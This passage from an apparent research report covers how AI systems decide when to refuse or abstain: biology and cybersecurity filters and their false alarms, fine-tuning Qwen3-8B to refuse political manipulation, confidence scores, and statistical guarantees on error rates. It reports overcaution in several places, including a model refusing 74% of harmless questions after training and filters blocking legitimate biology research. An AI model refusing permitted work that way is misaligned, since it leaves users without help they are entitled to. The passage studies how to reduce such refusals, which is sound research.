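It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have done this work before the launch. The company keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help it identify false alarms, and real requests may have revealed exceptions that its staff had not thought of. If so, that is a reason to launch first, but it also means that biologists had to deal with the filter's false alarms while Anthropic improved it.

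Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked after the revision. Fable 5.1 kept the same limits in September, but Opus 5 now answered the blocked biology requests. Anthropic judged the new model more capable in biology than its predecessor but still below its next risk level. In the announcement, Anthropic also said the 85% reduction applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower description than before. The cybersecurity filter changed more, and users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

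Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says Fable still has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can instead apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

A false alarm can also cost the user money. As of September, Anthropic charged for biology requests that its filter blocked before the model replied. The charge was meant to deter coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic charged separately for the fallback model's answer, less a credit for some of the cost of switching. It said biology was among the categories with the lowest rates of false alarms.

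In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes a conservative approach to dual-use requests and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### Refusing only the harmful part of a subject

The August revision still blocked whole fields of biology. López-Ávila and colleagues tried to draw a more precise boundary by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other political questions.

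They first generated about 40,000 manipulative requests, working down from a broad topic to a specific aim and a type of person who might ask. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself when instructed to refuse, and a second model, WildGuard, checked them. After one attempt, almost 20% of the requests had no usable refusal. Discarding those requests could have removed the hardest examples from the training data. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share to 0.2%.

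Training on these refusals alone made the model refuse too much. Its refusal rate on manipulative political requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its average rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the questions in XSTest, up from 2%. These questions are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Because the model refused so many of them, its low rate of unsafe replies is weak evidence that it could recognise harm.

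The researchers then added examples of requests that the model should answer, and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. This limited the spread of refusals. In one comparison, false refusals on XSTest were 15% when the example answers came from an outside dataset and 5% when Qwen3-8B wrote them and WildGuard checked them. The version trained on the Qwen3-8B answers gave slightly more unsafe replies.

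The most useful addition was about 5,000 permitted requests that closely resembled barred ones. Each had the same subject as a manipulative request but a harmless purpose. López-Ávila and colleagues tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals of permitted requests fell from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals of barred ones fell from 92% to 88%.

If a civics tutor received 10,000 political requests, 100 of them manipulative, then at the measured rates the model without the added examples would refuse 92 of the manipulative requests and about 3,260 of the permitted ones. With the added examples, it would refuse 88 manipulative requests and about 410 permitted ones, so it would answer four more manipulative requests and about 2,850 more legitimate ones. The real number of false refusals would probably be lower in both cases, because most political questions are further from the boundary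 than the test questions were.

The evidence covers only one topic and comes mostly from one small model. WildGuard both checked the training data and graded the refusals, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the results. López-Ávila and colleagues add that drawing the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information is a value judgment, and that developers should be open about where they draw it.

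A topic filter depends on harmful requests differing from harmless ones. A request for propaganda usually differs from a question about how an election works, but a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker could ask the same question about growing a virus. A classifier can't distinguish identical requests by their text alone, although the rest of the conversation may provide clues. Drug development has similar overlaps. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

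### Checking who is asking

A developer can instead check the person or organisation making the request. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security.

The company has since turned these exemptions into formal programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs biologists to a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams to a Cyber Verification Program. Participants in the life sciences programme get safeguards designed for professional research, but the model's other restrictions stay in place. Anthropic also says that rare-disease projects in its grant programme may qualify for exemptions if the biology classifiers interfere with their work. OpenAI limits its programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers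 their biosafety and security controls.

Verification works by reducing the share of askers who would misuse a correct answer. In the example from the previous section, that share was 2 in 1,000 and the break-even share was about 1 in 10,000. If vetting admits every honest asker, it has to exclude 95% of misusers to break even. If it admits only a tenth of honest askers, it has to exclude 99.5% of misusers, because fewer honest users benefit. Demanding more paperwork can make a programme worse if it discourages honest applicants more than determined misusers.

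Vetting also takes time and leaves people out. When the export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the life sciences programme as one for organisations that do legitimate research, which may exclude students and independent scientists. The vaccine researcher could then get the stronger model's answer through a verified laboratory, but a student with the same question would get the fallback.

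## Getting a confidence score from a language model

A confidence rule needs a confidence score for each answer but does not depend on who is asking. Designers can get this score in several ways, which differ in how much access to the model they need and how much computation they use.

| Score | Access needed | Cost on top of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
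| P(True), the model's judgement that its answer is true | Token probabilities | One short extra call |
| P(IK), the model's judgement that it knows the answer | Token probabilities, or the weights if the designer trains it | One short call before answering |
| Confidence stated in words | Replies only | A few more words |
| Agreement among samples, semantic entropy | Replies only | Often about ten full answers |
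| Probe on hidden states | The model's activations | Almost none once trained |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the sum is −0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. Longer answers tend to get lower sums, so some designers divide the sum by the number of tokens.

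The choice between the sum and the average can matter a great deal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares them on multiple-choice questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the sum had an AUROC of 0.75 and the average had 0.56.

Token probabilities also depend on wording. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models' APIs don't give customers token probabilities, which rules out the method for many designers.

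### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". Phalod's version divides this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

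On ARC-Challenge, P(True) raised the Qwen model's AUROC to 0.89, well above either token score. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, P(True) reached only 0.67, while the summed log-probability reached 0.74 without an extra call. The much smaller TinyLlama scored 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so it usually rated its wrong answers above its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception will probably also judge it to be true when asked to check its answer.

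Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. This can save the compute needed to generate an answer that the system would then withhold. A designer who can't train the model can instead ask it whether it could answer correctly and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This works with any model and any kind of output, including code, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), most models' average stated confidence was between 95% and 99%. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 89% and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.81. Replacing its stated confidence with P(True) lowered the AUROC to 0.51, no better than guessing.

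The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reported a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On mathematics problems in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.56 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.90 on olympiad problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A designer therefore has to test the particular model on the kind of question it will get.

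### Comparing several answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. The designer can sample several answers and use the share that agree as the score. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, takes account of the whole spread of answers. It puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then computes:

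*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model gives these five answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Five sampled answers | Groups by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra"; "It's Canberra"; "The capital is Canberra"; "Canberra, Australia"; "That would be Canberra" | 5 | 0 |
| An obscure birthday | "3 July"; "July 3rd"; "He was born on 3 July"; "15 June"; "1 January" | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |

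For the birthday, the calculation is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95. If the designer compared exact wording instead, all five answers to each question would count as different. Both questions would then score ln 5, or 1.61, and the model would seem just as unsure about Canberra as about the birthday.

The grouping step can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model seemed uncertain even though the answers were compatible. Long replies need more work because the system has to split them into single claims and write questions to test each one.

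Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy from ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.79. P(True), entropy based on wording and a classifier trained on the model's internal state all scored between 0.69 and 0.70. That comparison used older models, such as LLaMA 2, and sampling doesn't always help newer ones. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on six benchmarks. Agreement gave the better ranking on all six for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence was better on all six, even though agreement required generating ten answers. However, Zhang and colleagues say that agreement still works better on short factual questions.

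### Probes and past results

A probe for correctness works like the biology probe on Claude Opus 5, except that the designer trains it on right and wrong answers instead of barred and permitted requests. It uses the model's activations, also called hidden states, so customers of a closed model can't build one. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from different datasets than its test questions.

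Zhang and colleagues propose using the model's record on past tasks. Their system, XConf, stores each task with the model's stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new answer, XConf finds 50 similar tasks with similar stated confidence and calculates how often the model was right. It then gives the model some of this record, prompts it for a revised confidence score, and averages that score with the success rate.

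In tests where Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out tasks in simulated apps, XConf had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the model's stated confidence. XConf needs only one full answer and a short extra call, but someone or something other than the model has to grade the record of its past answers. When the model graded them itself, the record was worse than one with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as correct.

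### Turning a score into a probability

The threshold *L*/(1 + *L*) works only if the score is a real probability. A designer can convert a raw score by grading a sample of answers and fitting a logistic curve, a method called Platt scaling. One version uses log-odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) + *b*

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *p* is the corrected probability. Fitting means finding the values of *a* and *b* that make the graded results most likely.

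Suppose a model stated 99% confidence for 100 answers, of which 90 were right, and 80% for another 100, of which 60 were right. The log-odds of 99% and 80% are 4.60 and 1.39, while those of 90% and 60% are 2.20 and 0.41. The slope is therefore *a* = (2.20 − 0.41)/(4.60 − 1.39) = 0.56, and *b* comes to −0.37. The curve also gives corrected values for the confidence levels in between:

| Stated confidence | Corrected probability |
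|---|---|
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% |

With a penalty of 9, this model reaches the 90% threshold when its stated confidence is 99%. Without the correction, a designer would also accept answers with a stated confidence of 90%. Those answers are right 70% of the time, so each would score 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points on average.

Recalibration helps the designer set the right threshold, but it doesn't change AUROC as long as *a* is positive, because the answers stay in the same order.

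### What makes GPT-4o abstain

All these methods measure confidence from outside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses its own confidence when it decides whether to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. They measured confidence from the probability of the chosen answer in the first round and recalibrated it on 1,000 other questions.

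GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, along a direction computed from questions on which it had high and low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7% when steered towards high confidence.

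The 77% figure depends partly on the prompt, which said it was "better to be safe than sorry" and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The study left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so a current model may well have a different indifference point.

A model can use its confidence and still abstain poorly. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but this raised its accuracy on those it answered only from 64% to 69%. Its recalibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so an external threshold on that confidence would probably have removed far more of the errors. GPT-4o also followed threshold instructions loosely. When told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence.

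### A separate score for unanswerable questions

All the questions in the GPT-4o study had answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Most models received 150 of each. Wagner sorted the results into questions that the model answered correctly, answerable questions that it got wrong, and unanswerable questions.

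For each question, Wagner recorded two measures of output confidence: the average token log-probability and the uncertainty over the first token. Wagner also recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, then trained simple classifiers of the same type on each source so that the hidden states would not benefit from a more powerful method.

A third classifier's only input was which words the question contained. Wagner also ran the comparison on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

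| Task | Output confidence | Hidden-state probe | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | 0.64–0.84 | 0.59–0.88 | Not tested |
| Answerable or unanswerable (SelfAware) | 0.54–0.67 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.87 |
| Sound or false premise (CREPE) | 0.50–0.58 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.59 |

Output confidence indicates fairly well whether an answer is right, but it is a poor guide to whether the question can be answered. On Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Because confidence barely distinguishes the last two groups, a threshold that removes the wrong answers will also remove many unanswerable questions. The probe's average scores for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so it clearly separated the unanswerable questions but scored right and wrong answers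 almost the same.

The probe's near-perfect results on SelfAware overstate what it can do. The benchmark's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical. A classifier that only counts words therefore reaches 0.87 without any information about the model.

CREPE is a fairer test because its questions with and without false premises come from the same forum. On CREPE, output confidence performed close to chance, and the probes' advantage was much smaller. A simpler probe, based on the difference between average hidden states, did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78. Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise scored 0.67 at best.

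Telling a model to challenge false premises also worked badly. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions. When Wagner used the probe to choose which questions got the instruction, the rates fell to 42% and 14%. About a quarter of CREPE questions have a false premise, so in 1,000 questions the model would make 185 justified challenges and about 430 unjustified ones with the instruction alone. With the probe, it would make 105 of each.

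#### The two-threshold policy

Wagner proposes giving each problem its own threshold. The system answers only if both conditions hold:

answerability score ≥ *τ*ₐ and confidence score ≥ *τ*_c

Under this policy, the question about the obscure birthday should pass the answerability test but fail the confidence test. The *Casino Royale* question should fail the answerability test even if the model assigns high confidence to 2006. A designer who used only a confidence threshold would have to set it very high to screen out unanswerable questions, and would lose many correct answers.

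Wagner compared the policies under two limits, each with a statistical guarantee. The system could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions, and at most 50% of the answerable questions that the model would get wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy kept 75% of the model's correct answers, compared with 31% for the single confidence threshold. A classifier that combined both scores into one number kept 81%, but it doesn't let the designer control each kind of error separately.

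These percentages come from only 16 correct answers, of which the policies kept 12, 5 and 13. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random divisions of the data, the two-threshold policy met the limits in 68 and covered 59% of correct answers on average. In the main test, the policy met both limits on only two of the five models. The 50% limit is lenient, and Wagner tried stricter limits but could not guarantee any of them on any model.

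The evidence that a single confidence score misses unanswerable questions is stronger than the evidence for any particular gain in coverage. Wagner didn't test semantic entropy or any large model, and larger models may be better at recognising a bad question when asked to.

### Wrong answers that the model repeats

Suppose a model says "Sydney" all five times when asked for the capital of Australia. The semantic entropy of its answers is 0, the same as for five answers of "Canberra". In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by sampling 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the original answer. They then tested how well each score separated right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

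| Score | AUROC when errors vary | AUROC when errors repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Every method did worse on repeated errors than on errors that varied. Semantic entropy fell from excellent to roughly chance, while the probe held up best. Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because it gives a right answer and a wrong one the same probability if their raw scores are equal. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer errors that varied, but their repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

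Reasoning before answering can make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights the same. On a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, although the models made fewer errors overall. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers were more likely to be wrong when their log-probability was higher. A designer who turns on reasoning should therefore retest the confidence score before using the old threshold.

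Tests of frontier models mostly have to rely on stated confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six leading companies 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, its stated confidence was at least 90% for all 123 answers, but only 83% were right. Discarding answers below 90% confidence would not have removed any errors. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more, and the same threshold would have kept 79% of its answers and cut its error rate from about 11% to 5%.

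When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the six models' stated confidence was at least 80% for 72% of their wrong answers. A review of the grading found that some of these answers were correct, which reduced the share to about 50%. The exact figure is uncertain in such a small test, but even at 50%, a confidence threshold of 80% would have let through half of the errors.

A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. This raised the AUROC for detecting repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

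It may work less well when both models tend to fail on the same questions, as Sánchez's six models did. Of the questions that at least one of the six got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more under the original grading and 14% under the revised grading.

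## Setting the threshold and proving an error rate

A designer who knows the penalty *L* and trusts the model's probabilities can calculate the threshold directly. But the penalty is often too hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car handing control back to its driver. The designer can instead choose a maximum error rate and use labelled questions to find a threshold that meets it.

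### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the confidence threshold on the ten invented questions lets through more answers at each step:

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Wrong per question answered | Wrong per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 75% | 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 60% | 7 | 1 | 14% | 10% |
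| 50% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 9 | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the share of answers that are wrong against coverage, and each threshold is one point on the curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv credit the curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and Wiener. A designer who will accept a 15% error rate would choose the 60% threshold, which gives seven answers.

When coverage grows, the error rate per answer can rise or fall, as we saw with the earlier thresholds. The number of wrong answers per question asked never falls, because an extra answer can add an error but can't remove one. Some of the guarantees below depend on this difference.

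*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence scores by the area under the curve, where lower is better. Averaging the selective risk at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% gives 12.8% for the ten questions. A score that ranked all seven right answers first would get 6.5%, and a random ranking would average 30%.

Even with a perfect ranking, a system must abstain on some questions if the model's error rate is above the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the minimum. If a model is wrong on a share *μ* of all questions and the target error rate among answered questions is *α*, the system must abstain on at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of them all. Reducing the error rate from 30% to 10% means abstaining on at least 22% of questions. In one of the paper's tasks, finding names in text, a 72-billion-parameter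 model with a 24% error rate must abstain at least 15.6% of the time to reach 10%. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate must abstain at least 35.6% of the time. Real scores rank answers imperfectly, so a system that uses them must abstain more often than these minimums.

### From an observed rate to a guarantee

A threshold with a 10% error rate on the designer's labelled questions may have a higher rate on new ones. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) picked the threshold whose observed error rate just met a 5% target in each of 1,000 simulated data sets. The true error rate was above 5% in about half of them.

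The simplest guarantee comes from a run of answers without an error. Suppose the designer fixes the threshold, then collects 59 answers that pass it and finds that all of them are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate. The designer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Here, 95% confidence means that a system with an error rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

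In general, the number of error-free answers needed is the smallest whole number *n* that satisfies:

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

*α* is the target error rate and *δ* is the accepted chance of a false certificate. With *δ* at 5%, a 10% target needs 29 error-free answers and a 1% target needs 299. Only answered questions count, so a system that answers 40% of questions needs about 148 labelled questions to produce the 59 answers required for a 5% target.

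When some answers are wrong, the designer calculates an upper bound on the error rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is exactly *δ*. With one error, the number of answers needed for a 5% target rises from 59 to 93, and with two it rises to 124. The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. It is much looser when error rates are low, so certifying 5% takes 600 error-free answers instead of 59.

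Choosing between several thresholds takes a few more steps:

1. Set aside labelled questions that nobody has used to train the model or the confidence score.
2. Write down the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each threshold, count the answers that pass and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on each error rate, corrected for the number of thresholds.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target, or report that none qualifies.

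Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled questions, five candidate thresholds and a target of 10%:

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound, uncorrected | Upper bound, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 90% | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| 85% | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| 80% | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 30.0% | 32.5% | 33.5% |

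Each uncorrected bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the five is too low could be as high as 25%. The Bonferroni correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds, which here means calculating each bound at 99% confidence. The designer would then choose the 90% threshold, and the model would answer 300 questions instead of 350.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The designer tests the thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. A false certificate can occur only if the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes, so every test can use the full 5%. In the example, the first three thresholds pass and the fourth fails, so the designer can use the 85% threshold.

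Another option, which Wagner used, is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and certify it on a second. Only one threshold is tested on the second set, so the result needs no correction for the search, but splitting the questions makes each set smaller. Wagner's certification sets held 18 to 22 answerable questions that the model got wrong. Even if the system had declined to answer all of them, a set with 20 could only have certified that it answers fewer than about 14% of such questions.

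The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated for any of this, but a poor score reduces coverage. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, applied the same 10% target to two scores for Qwen3-4B on science questions. The system answered 85% of questions when the score was the probability of the chosen answer, but only 5% when the score came from a probe.

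An error-rate target can also let through answers that lose more points than they gain. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% adds 50 answers, of which 13 are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, those answers score 37 − 117 = −80 points, even though the average error rate stays within the target. A designer who knows the penalty should therefore treat the certified threshold as a minimum and raise it if the answers just above it lose points overall.

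### Guarantees per answer given

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the error rate on the questions a model answers, with a probability, 1 − *δ*, that the designer chooses. It searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, so with 5,000 labelled examples it tries 13 thresholds and divides *δ* by 13. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method accepted almost 60% of the images and guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct label would be among the classifier's top five guesses for at least 98% of those accepted.

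Halving the range works best when the error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls, which it didn't do for the ten questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may therefore end at a threshold that misses the target. But the method returns the bound for its final threshold, so a designer can check whether it meets the target.

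In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou adapted the approach to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, calling it confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC). They prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, CIC either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate per answer is at most *α*. The proof requires fixing a list of thresholds in advance and correcting for the number of thresholds on it.

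The version that Dong and Shinnou ran takes its candidate thresholds from the calibration scores and uses the full *δ* for each one. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but their procedure continues after a failure and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, so the proof doesn't cover it.

In their tests, this version usually kept the error rate within the target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 16.8% of all questions. With a 10% target, it answered 86.5% of them and was wrong on 9.2% of those answers. With a 5% target, it answered 66% and was wrong on 4.4%.

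The weaker Vicuna-13B got a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and its average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. A weak model is most likely to get a threshold when its calibration questions happen to be easy. Under the guarantee, every failure to find a threshold counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of the thresholds issued are safe.

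### Guarantees per question asked

If a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 400 and gets 40 of those wrong, its error rate is 4% per question asked and 10% per question answered. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second figure.

The conformal abstention method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits the first. It picks the lowest threshold at which:

(errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

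Here *n* is the number of labelled questions, including those the system declines, and the added 1 allows for a possible error on the next question. In the 1,000-question example, the 80% threshold gives 41/1,001, or 4.1%, which meets a 5% target even though one answer in ten is wrong. A system that answered 5% of questions and got them all wrong would also meet that target. Dividing the limit per question asked by coverage gives the limit per answer, so a 5% limit at 40% coverage allows up to 12.5% of answers to be wrong.

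This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have drawn, so a particular set may by chance produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with a chosen probability, but these need a wider safety margin. With 1,000 questions, the average guarantee adds about 0.1 percentage points to the observed error rate. At 95% confidence, the simplest of the other versions adds 3.9 points, and those with tighter bounds add less.

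The average guarantee relies on conformal risk control, a general theorem for losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Errors per question asked meet this condition, but errors per answer can rise, so *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives only a guarantee that holds in the limit as the calibration set grows.

An earlier method tried to avoid the problem by adding up points. With a 10% target, each accepted right answer counts −0.1 and each accepted wrong answer +0.9, so 400 accepted answers with 40 errors total zero. The method chose the most lenient threshold with a total of −1 or below. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which this rule's error rate exceeds the target, even though every question comes independently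 from the same source. The paper's method starts from a threshold already certified as safe and searches only a limited distance beyond it. It controls errors per answer, but only on average over calibration sets.

### Removing claims from a long answer

A biography may contain thirty correct claims and two wrong ones, and abstaining from the whole answer would discard the correct claims too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into claims, score each claim, and remove those that score below a threshold. They then merge the remaining claims into a shorter answer.

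The threshold is set by finding, for each labelled question, the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims. With 50 questions and a target of 80% fully correct answers, the threshold is the 41st lowest of these cut-offs. If the next question comes from the same source, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between or after the other 50. The chance that the threshold is strict enough for that question is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%.

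Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method on GPT-4. For biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no false claims from under a third to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

An empty answer counts as correct, so a system could meet the target by deleting everything. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions in half for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, although some of that variation comes from the small test halves.

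| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Selective classification (Geifman and El-Yaniv) | Wrong answers per question answered | With a chosen probability, for the threshold and bound it returns |
| CIC with correction (Dong and Shinnou) | Wrong answers per question answered | With a chosen probability, counting "no threshold" as a success |
| Search from a safe threshold (Wang and colleagues) | Wrong answers per question answered | On average over calibration sets |
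| Conformal abstention (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues) | Wrong answers per question asked | On average, or with a chosen probability in some versions |
| Conformal factuality (Mohri and Hashimoto) | Answers with at least one false claim, per question asked | On average over calibration sets |

### Exchangeability and reliable labels

All of these guarantees assume that the labelled questions are like the ones the system will receive. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that, for any set of labelled and new questions, every order is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy it. In the argument about 51 positions, exchangeability makes every position equally likely.

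If new questions tend to be harder, their cut-offs fall in the higher positions more often, and the 41/51 figure no longer holds. This shift doesn't show up in the calculation, which gives the same certificate whether the questions come from last year, a benchmark or a sample of real traffic. Only the last resembles what users will ask. Questions can also depend on one another. Fifty-nine questions about the same contract provide much less evidence than 59 about different contracts, because one misreading could affect them all.

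The model and its instructions must also stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for a target error rate of 10%. Switching to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning then raised the error rate from 7% to 20%. A designer should therefore recalibrate after every change to the model, the prompt or the confidence score.

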